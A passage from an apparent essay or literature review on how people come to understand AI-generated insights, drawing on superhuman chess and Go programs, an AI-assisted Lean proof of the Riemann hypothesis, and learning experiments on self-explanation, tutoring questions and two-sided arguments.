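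People already know that losing something now can lead to a larger gain later, but they missed that the idea applied here. AlphaZero's concepts may be similar, since Schut and colleagues think they often combine known ideas in positions where players following human principles would avoid them. In Malfatti's terms, the learners in this experiment had to revise a belief about when an idea applies, as many confused people need to do. But here the revision raised the learners' scores at once.

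### Go after the programs

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for a decade. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, they asked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, for its own choice in the same position, and compared the chances of winning:

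quality = 100% − (win rate of the program's move − win rate of the player's move)

If the program's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the quality of the player's move is 97%. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game on record. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

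The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Novelty had been slowly declining because the growing record of old games left fewer early moves untried, but it jumped when quality did. Novel moves also improved. Before the programs, they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was 0.09 points.

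Professionals could have achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line improved as well. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if people had played them before 2016. Moves copied from those games would then no longer have counted as new, but the trend in novelty hardly changed.

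Memorised sequences therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Players may still have memorised smaller things, such as a good reply to a common local pattern. They could also have learned a move that KataGo rejects from another program. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better play. Their data are historical and include no comparison group of professionals who lived through the same years without AlphaGo.

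More recent work suggests that players adopted part of the programs' style without matching their skill. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much parts of the board depend on each other. They added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together in KataGo's forecast of who would own them. They then combined these links into a single number called tension. When tension is high, one move can affect many areas.

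Stronger amateurs produce less tension in their games, so general improvement would not raise it. Yet professional games since 2016 have more tension than earlier ones, almost as much as games between strong programs. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates stay low. But tension began to rise around 2008, when programs were improving but could not beat top professionals, so AlphaGo can't have started the rise.

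Learning from programs may also make players more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that as players on an online chess platform received more AI feedback, they used a smaller variety of openings as a group. This is compatible with the Go results, because Shin and colleagues measured novelty by comparing each game with past games. Novelty by that measure can rise even as variety falls, if everyone abandons tradition for the same new ideas. Ideas in a research field could also become less varied if its members all learn from one AI.

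### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts through examples, so they didn't have to describe them in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models will need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one side has. Chess players talk about "forks" and "pins" because explaining each idea every time would slow discussion too much. A useful word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a model's concept is the same as theirs. If researchers find a part of a network that tracks something like sentiment, calling it "sentiment" hides how it may differ from the human concept.

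Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any concept with the words they already have, but think that long descriptions are too cumbersome to combine into further ideas, the way English combines "house" and "boat". They also say that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. On Hills's account, someone who can only repeat the word has gained very little.

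A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. In their experiments, the researchers added a new word and adjusted its numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until putting the word in a request produced the intended kind of answer. They made one word that controls the length of answers, another that makes answers more varied, and a third for a model's own standard of a good answer.

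Hewitt's post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes asking models to explain such words. The team had trained one of the words on very terse, single-sentence answers. When asked for synonyms, the small model Gemma offered "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when the team asked Gemma for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, it replied with a few clipped words. "Lack" reproduced the style better than a plain request for a single sentence, and it worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

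The researchers judge a model's explanation of a word by putting it back into a request and checking whether the model behaves the same way. The explanation "lack" passes this test but would mislead any person who read it. An explanation can therefore be accurate for a model and useless to a human reader, so finding out whether people have learned a machine's concept requires testing people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach its concept through examples and quizzes, and that people then predict whether new cases fall under it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a harder test, which is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems they could not solve before.

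### What players have and readers lack

Schut and colleagues chose world champions because new ideas were most likely to be just beyond what such players could find alone. An experienced alignment researcher may be in a similar position with an AI's analysis. But chess ratings show who the best players are, while Kim points out that in fields such as medicine even good doctors disagree. It is harder to know who is ready to learn the answer to a question that confuses everyone.

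Players also learn from examples that someone has already sorted. The grandmasters saw only four solved puzzles per concept, but the researchers had chosen all four to show the same idea, and the players could draw on a lifetime of other positions. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how Go professionals used to study tournament games and discuss them with each other. Go programs later let them see how an AI would play in many positions. A conceptual text usually contains a few examples. An AI could easily write more, but a reader who doesn't yet grasp the concept can't tell whether they are good.

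Feedback is the hardest advantage to replace. A Go player can try a move and immediately see how the program's forecast changes, and can later find out whether the idea wins games. This matters most when a new idea seems wrong. One grandmaster called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural", but AlphaZero's wins were a good reason to take it seriously. When an AI's analysis of agency seems unnatural to an expert, the expert may hold a mistaken belief or the analysis may be bad, and they can't play a game to find out which. A computer can check even a proof that nobody yet understands, but as with logical induction, it can't check whether the definitions are the right ones.

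The chess result also comes from only the small share of candidate concepts that passed a test of teachability. In Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without any machine and could not learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. Machines could add to what people knew only when a strategy fell between these two extremes. Kim expects that people will be unable to understand some of what machines know. The ideas alignment researchers most need may not be teachable.

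## What has happened in mathematics as AI proofs outpace human understanding?

In mathematics, people can establish that a result is correct without understanding why. They write the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, most often Lean, checks every step. The difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why used to matter little because, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *After Math*, nobody could build a very complicated proof without first seeing, at least partly, why the theorem was true. During 2026, AI systems have produced such proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

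### Seventeen million lines

Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as the claim that the primes never stray too far from their expected pattern. More exactly, a standard formula predicts how many primes lie below x, and its error stays at roughly √x, however large x gets. For example, the formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The error of 130 is small beside the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

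Riemann stated this in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Apart from some harmless exceptions, each point where the function equals zero adds a ripple to the error, and the ripple grows faster the further right the zero lies. According to the hypothesis, all these zeros lie on one vertical line, the critical line, where each ripple grows only like √x.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Theorem 1 in one version Alpöge looked at began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½.

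The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
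3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched. This rules out a proof of something easier under the same name.
4. *The logic is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

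Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Nobody had to follow the argument for any of this, and only the first check required someone to understand even the statement.

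Volunteers immediately tried to find out what was in the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, writes that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument took up 6.6% of the proof. The rest developed the mathematics it relied on, including many established theories not yet in Lean's library. When the volunteers used automated tools to delete everything the final theorems didn't use, they could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled.

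On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. A second edition of about 300,000 lines includes documentation and is meant for people to read. The compact edition proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks too. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the rewrite takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Jay estimates, using the original's ratio of lines to pages, that the rewrite corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. So more than 99% of the original's length was unnecessary, and a few people with an AI removed it in five days. The proof is now far easier to study, but no one learned from the rewrite why the theorem is true.

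### What people can explain so far

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The best digested was a human-readable proof that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down in finite time. The second was a similar result for fluids with friction. Its paper's strategy is broadly clear, but the paper still needs a proper rewrite. The result on the Riemann hypothesis came last.

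Mathematicians have since worked out the overall shape of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into three steps. The first proves that a certain combination of sums over the primes stays below about x^(1/2), allowing for an arbitrarily small addition to the exponent, throughout ranges of x as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this bound. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 instead of 0.5 would produce a ripple of around 10^7.2, or 16 million, at x = 10¹², where the bound is about one million. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs every zero on the right of the line with one on the left. If there are none on the right, all of them must therefore lie on the line.

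Specialists know the methods of the second and third steps well. The difficult step is the first, which uses long chains of a construction called a theta lift, along with a lot of modern number theory.

Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling and two other estimates, and proves those two from published theorems. It reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, though it works through the simplest case in full. The newest account, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026), gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind. Holtz says that she does not derive the arithmetic part of the bound.

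Both accounts therefore don't explain the hard part of the proof. Someone who has studied them could answer some questions about new cases. For example, they could work out that if the ceiling were x^(0.6) instead of x^(0.5), the same reasoning would show only that no zero lies to the right of 0.6. But they couldn't explain why the ceiling is as low as it is, which is the part of the proof that contains the new ideas.

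Two weeks is very little time. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon.

Readable accounts also raise a problem, because a certificate covers only the Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier result, OpenAI's proof about fluids with friction, which came as a manuscript and a Lean version. They showed that the two do not correspond. Readers who trusted the manuscript because Lean had accepted "the proof" were relying on a check of a different argument.

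### Results that experts absorbed

Experts have caught up with other AI results much sooner, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a polynomial map in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5, that has a constant non-zero determinant but sends different points to the same place. It therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the map's degree as 7.

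Tao soon wrote a post called *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noting that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. Where the map came from still needed explaining. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) objects that Tao's digestion, as Tao himself disclosed, reported thoughts that an AI generated while he was writing the post. Weinreich compares this to a chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and acts only as a messenger, copying each one's moves against the other, which guarantees the novice one win or two draws.

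The comparison seems too harsh for Tao, who could follow and question what the AI told him. But Weinreich is right that a published explanation is no longer good evidence that its author understands the subject. This also applies to Rubinstein's guide, which he presents as an aid to studying the proof.

Better evidence comes from people who did something new with an AI's result. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that the model used methods from a nearby part of algebraic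 number theory that people working on such problems did not usually use. Will Sawin then found a better proof, which he couldn't have done by only repeating the first one.

In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. By November, Ye (2026) had a new proof of the two-thirds bound, presented in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* and based on papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined the methods of those papers 26 years before Claude. To ask that, a reader has to separate the ideas the AI's argument depends on from the way the AI wrote it, and recognise those ideas in older work.

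Sometimes this happens before publication. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades, researchers had wanted a method that finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November 2026. Aaronson reported on his blog that month that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Simplifying the ideas is a fair test of understanding, because the three had to know what they could leave out.

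All of these results were much shorter than the Riemann proof, and most were close to what experts already knew. By contrast, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that an amateur with school-level mathematics obtained a correct AI proof of one of Erdős's problems. How much people understand of an AI's proof depends heavily on what they already know, much as Boyd's experienced boxer learns more than a beginner from the same sentence.

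### From a first proof to a textbook

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes what has to happen before a proof contributes to its field. Tao starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time it fails. Pursuing that goal alone produces many incorrect proofs, so somebody has to verify them. Even the people who prompted the AI may not understand a verified proof, so somebody also has to explain it. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with the right proof in place of the first one.

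Tao's five stages are generation, verification, exposition, acceptance by the community, and canonicalisation. He thinks the last is the slowest and most valuable, and points out that AI systems owe their success to it because they trained on theories that people had already put in order. Because AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, Tao predicts that unexplained and unabsorbed proofs will pile up before each later stage. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released and verified within a day, but its exposition was still incomplete in early December. Ye's paper takes the two-thirds bound into community acceptance and perhaps the beginning of canonicalisation.

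Tao finds the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI-written proofs almost flawless, but says the AI systems often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over, or even obscure, the newest parts of an argument. He also thinks that a proof can be too polished. When a person writes up a proof, the parts that gave them trouble usually show it, through an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction", which helps readers see where to slow down. An AI that smooths the text removes this friction, so the routine steps and the difficult ones look equally easy.

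Polish may therefore deprive readers of information as well as making them overconfident. Tao's evidence is his own experience. As a young man he filled the margins of Jean Bourgain's papers with frustrated notes, and by working through them he came to understand how Bourgain thought. Readers with less talent or patience might have given up, and we wouldn't hear from them. A clearly written paper can still tell readers where to slow down. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, holds that whoever proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which are already well known. But writers must know which steps are new to do this, and Tao notes that AI tools often fail to place a result in the existing literature.

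Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for systematic differences between AI and human proofs. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order. For each one, a model saw only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions that it was allowed to cite. The researchers then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English edition, using the measure

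similarity = citations that both proofs use ÷ all the different citations in the two proofs

If Heath cites three items and the model cites five, including two of Heath's, they share two of the six distinct items, so the similarity is 0.33. Similarity averaged about 0.37 between AI and human proofs, and about 0.68 between repeated AI attempts at the same proposition. Around 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, axioms and other starting points, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call the models' style "building from the ground up". The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 for Heath's.

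Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the three models, took a truly different route from Euclid's in about 27% of cases. That share rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. Of the two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 departed from Euclid's route less often, in 7% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra more often, in 35%.

An expert who sees a citation to a famous theorem knows at once which idea the proof relies on. When a proof rebuilds everything from definitions, the expert has to recognise the idea without that help. That may be one reason why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to read, but Li and colleagues counted citations and didn't test readers. Part of the difference also comes from how citations are recorded, because the *Elements* lists many definitions that its proofs use without citing. And a proof from first principles might be easier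 for a beginner, who doesn't know the famous theorems.

To address unexplained proofs, Tao proposes a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no person can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. A talk has an advantage over a paper as a test of understanding, since the audience can ask about cases that the speaker didn't prepare. But it still tests only a sample of the speaker's understanding. Weinreich remarks that explaining an entire paper in full detail to a suitably sceptical audience often takes a whole graduate course.

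### Is a certified proof enough?

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede give the most developed argument that a certified proof is not enough to solve a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, discuss and use to make further progress. They think a real solution needs both, so a certified proof that nobody understands provides an answer but not a solution.

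They also point out that an argument can convey a grand idea without establishing that the theorem is true. As an example, they cite a well-known complaint by Jaffe and Quinn about William Thurston, one of the great geometers of the last century. Thurston had announced a major theorem with proofs that Jaffe and Quinn considered too incomplete. Jaffe and Quinn warned that such work could block a field instead of inspiring it.

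Most people in this debate appeal to an aim from Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". This is nearly the same as Soares's account of deconfusion, applied to mathematics. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter with a similar view, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (as quoted by Li and colleagues).

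Shortly after the Riemann announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede applied their view to it in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They value proofs partly because a mathematician can, in principle, check a proof alone instead of taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's checkers passed the proof is relying on the checkers, much as Jenny relied on a stranger for directions to the Sears Tower.

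The verdict was still valuable, so "empty" goes too far. Mathematicians had spent a century working out what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis and, as Yates explains, had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Once the hypothesis was certified, all of those conclusions became theorems, and nobody had to understand the proof to use them.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. He has acknowledged that he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and the number theorist Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, disagrees. Writing as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. He thinks Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when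 a proof couldn't exist unless its author understood it. Calegari compares Alpöge to someone who has taken a book off a library shelf so that everyone can now try to read it, though he later agreed with a reader that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit. Another reader objected that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, a vast theorem that mathematicians accept. That is a fair point about individuals, but different people wrote and understood the different parts of the classification.

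Tao and Calegari disagree less than they seem to. Both want people to understand the proof, and Tao's rule is about what to publish as a finished result. The argument for releasing the proof early is that Rubinstein, Holtz and the others could start working on it immediately, and that Alpöge didn't claim to have finished explaining it.

Weinreich wants mathematicians to stop using AI, because he thinks they understand best what they have written up themselves, and that reading other people's arguments can't replace this. The programmers who learned less when an AI wrote their code give his view some support. But Sawin and Ye each read an AI's result and then produced their own proof, which is evidence against it. When an AI proves a theorem first, mathematicians lose the chance to discover it but can still find a better proof. It is less clear whether many will bother, because the profession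 mostly rewards being first. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had.

### Without a proof checker

Mathematicians can wait to understand the proof because Lean's certificate is valid whether or not they do. Even if nobody ever explains the ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis will still be true, and so will the theorems that depend on it.

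Alignment researchers who read an AI's clarifying analysis have no such certificate of correctness. They can check the analysis only as well as they understand it.

Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before going through the steps, and warn that AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain elementary mistakes. A proof checker can correct a misleading first impression in mathematics, but readers of a conceptual argument have to correct it themselves by thinking harder, when the text gives them least reason to.

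Writing more of the argument in Lean would help only a little. Lean could easily confirm the algebra behind utility indifference. If someone thought to pose the question, it could even confirm that the agent won't repair the corroded wire. But it can't determine whether indifference is what people wanted.

The only check on the Riemann proof that needed human understanding was whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That was manageable because the statement is short, mathematicians had agreed on it for generations, and experts had vetted the Lean version beforehand. People working on deconfusion usually lack an agreed statement. Someone who wonders what it means for a system to reason about the real world has no statement to formalize in Lean, and by the time they had one, they would have finished most of the research.

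## What helps readers turn an AI's analysis into understanding?

Readers have no proof checker for an AI's conceptual analysis, so how much they understand depends partly on how they read it. Researchers have tested several ways to help, most of which leave some of the thinking to readers instead of giving them a finished explanation. Nearly all the trials used school mathematics, puzzles or short arguments, and the gains were mostly small.

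### Attempting the question first

Before reading the analysis, a reader can write down their own answer to its question, or a prediction of what it will conclude and why. They can then see exactly where the text contradicts them and, in Malfatti's terms, find out which part of their web of beliefs needs revising. Without this record, they may agree with every sentence and never notice that they used to believe the opposite.

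Having students struggle with a problem before they learn the method is a teaching practice older than language models. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) puts its benefit at about 0.36 standard deviations, rising to about 0.58 when teachers follow the recommended design closely.

In the first experiment of *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 1,200 people practise maths problems. Some attempted each problem before seeing the answer and others after seeing it, and some also saw an explanation by a language model. Everyone then answered new questions without help. People who had seen explanations did better than those who had seen only answers, and Kumar and colleagues found the largest benefit among those who had tried the problems first.

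In a second experiment, the explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People gained less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from the answer alone. The errors may have done so little harm because a slip in arithmetic can leave a good method intact, whereas an error in a conceptual analysis is more likely to be in the idea itself.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) set a task closer to conceptual work. They gave 393 people conflicting documents, some less trustworthy than others, and asked for an essay defending a decision about a local dispute. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and good use of the documents. Afterwards, participants had to recall what the documents said.

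| When people could use the AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry did best with the AI from the start, while those with thirty minutes did better if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant, but the individual differences in essay scores between the thirty-minute groups were not. With thirty minutes, people who had the AI throughout remembered significantly less than people who never had it. Those who got the AI only at the end wrote less one-sided essays than people without it, and made about as many arguments. A researcher who can spend several days on a question has even more time than the thirty-minute groups, and would probably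 do best to think about it alone before reading the AI's analysis.

### Explaining the idea back

After reading, a person can close the text and write an explanation of the idea in their own words, while an AI points out what is missing. Writing the explanation exposes gaps that people seldom notice otherwise. Tao has a similar rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on their result.

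In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 92 people an hour of calculus practice. Of these, 29 only solved problems, 35 also chose the reason for each answer from three options, and 28 wrote the reason themselves. An AI marked each written reason red, yellow or green, with comments, and showed a model explanation after two failed attempts.

The groups did not differ significantly on ordinary problems at the end, even though the people who wrote explanations had time to solve only 17 practice problems on average, compared with 59 for those who only practised.

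The final test also included unfamiliar questions, some of which left out a fact needed to answer them. For example, a question might describe a curve that follows one formula up to x = 2 and another beyond it, then ask whether the curve bends smoothly there without giving the slope on one side. The correct answer would be "not enough information". On these questions, people who had written explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher for their reasons than people who had only practised. They also picked the correct answer more often, by 9.3 points, but this difference was not significant. Their 7.3-point lead across all the written reasons was not significant either. Choosing reasons from a menu had no significant effect.

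One significant result among several overlapping measures, in groups of about 30, could be due to chance. The people who wrote explanations had also spent an hour learning how to score well with an AI marker, and an AI marked the final test. Its marks agreed with each of two human graders' marks about as well as the graders' marks agreed with each other, but some of the gain may still have come from that practice with the marker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate the effect of writing from that of the feedback or the model explanations. The result still deserves a larger trial, because readers of a conceptual argument need to be able to notice a missing premise.

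Explaining a concept may also make people more realistic about how well they understand it. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 85 students and recent graduates learn a concept with one of four versions of a chatbot. Users of the standard version rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their answers. Users of a version built around self-explanation rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. With about 21 people in each group, the difference in scores was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

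If the AI that wrote the analysis also marks the reader's explanation, it may mark a correction as a misunderstanding when the reader fixes a mistake in the analysis without pointing it out. Readers would do better to get comments from a different model or from a colleague who disagrees with the analysis.

### Questions and exercises instead of prose

An AI can also ask questions that lead readers to an explanation instead of giving it to them. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged arguments about divisive topics. Some saw an AI's assessment of the argument, others saw a question prompting them to assess it themselves, and a third group saw neither. The people who saw questions judged the logic better than both other groups.

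Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared questions with explanations. They recruited 400 adults who could not turn a simple fencing problem into an equation. In one practice problem, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fence and has a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. The equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one whole side. The AI tutor asked what the equation would be without a gate, and later whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then got the equation right.

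Some participants answered a tutor's questions after making an error. Others saw the correct equation after each attempt, either alone, with a standard explanation, or with both a standard explanation and an AI's account of their particular mistake. The tutor's questions led people to the right answer after 64% of their errors. On harder versions of the practised problems, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had read explanations. They had no advantage on a related problem that nobody had practised, or on one that combined several skills.

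People did not reliably learn more from the explanations than from the bare equation, and tailoring the explanations to each person's mistake made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that explanations helped. Asher and colleagues had deliberately recruited beginners, and they suggest that beginners may not be able to make much use of an explanation.

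Because of the questions, people spent 13.3 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 7 in the other groups, who might have caught up with six more minutes of practice. The result was also barely statistically significant, though it went against the researchers' published prediction that the questions would not help.

In Eleftheriou and colleagues' study, participants used a chatbot to work on a harder problem, a puzzle about weighing coins, and then answered a question that tested their understanding of it. Those whose chatbot gave guided hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than those who used the standard chatbot. This was the only difference in graded understanding that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

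Readers often skip help that they have to ask for. In a two-year trial cited by Asher and colleagues, students engaged with Khanmigo, an AI tutor they had to message first, in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. Exercises in an AI's analysis would therefore work better before the explanations they prepare readers for than at the end. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes similar tools, including an exam coach that makes students practise before they see answers. Instructors in that trial also used AI guides that only explained things, so we can't tell from its overall benefit how much the questioning contributed.

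Leading questions carry a risk in conceptual research that they don't carry in algebra. Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the correct equation, but an AI with a mistaken analysis can lead readers to the mistake as easily as to a correct conclusion. Readers may then believe it more firmly because they seem to have worked it out themselves, as people did with the false statements in Laukkonen and colleagues' anagram experiment. Open exercises are safer. For example, an AI analyzing "agent" could ask readers to classify a thermostat, an ant colony and a chess program, then offer a definition and ask for a case that the definition misclassifies.

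### Arguments on both sides

An AI can give the best case both for and against its conclusion. This should interrupt the feeling of clarity that Nguyen thinks makes people stop looking for errors.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each format.

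| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, while arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share they accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. People who saw both sides were still wrong four times in ten. People found the two-sided format helpful 72% of the time, compared with 83% for the one-sided argument.

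The benefit may depend on what readers already know. When people thought they could solve a problem given more time, 64% of their judgments were correct with arguments for both sides, compared with 47% with the answer alone. When people said they already knew the answer, about 62% were correct with both arguments and 80% with the answer alone. Few cases were of this second kind, but an AI that argues well for both sides might talk an expert out of a correct view.

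Palod and colleagues tested whether people could judge the answer they were shown, but did not measure what those people learned. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 628 participants that examined their later independent decisions. The system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. These explanations improved people's own decision-making more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice.

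Contrasts of this kind suit readers who hold a mistaken belief. If readers write down their own answers first, the AI doesn't have to guess what they believe. It can say which of their assumptions it rejects and why, and they can object.

### Compressing research into a few papers

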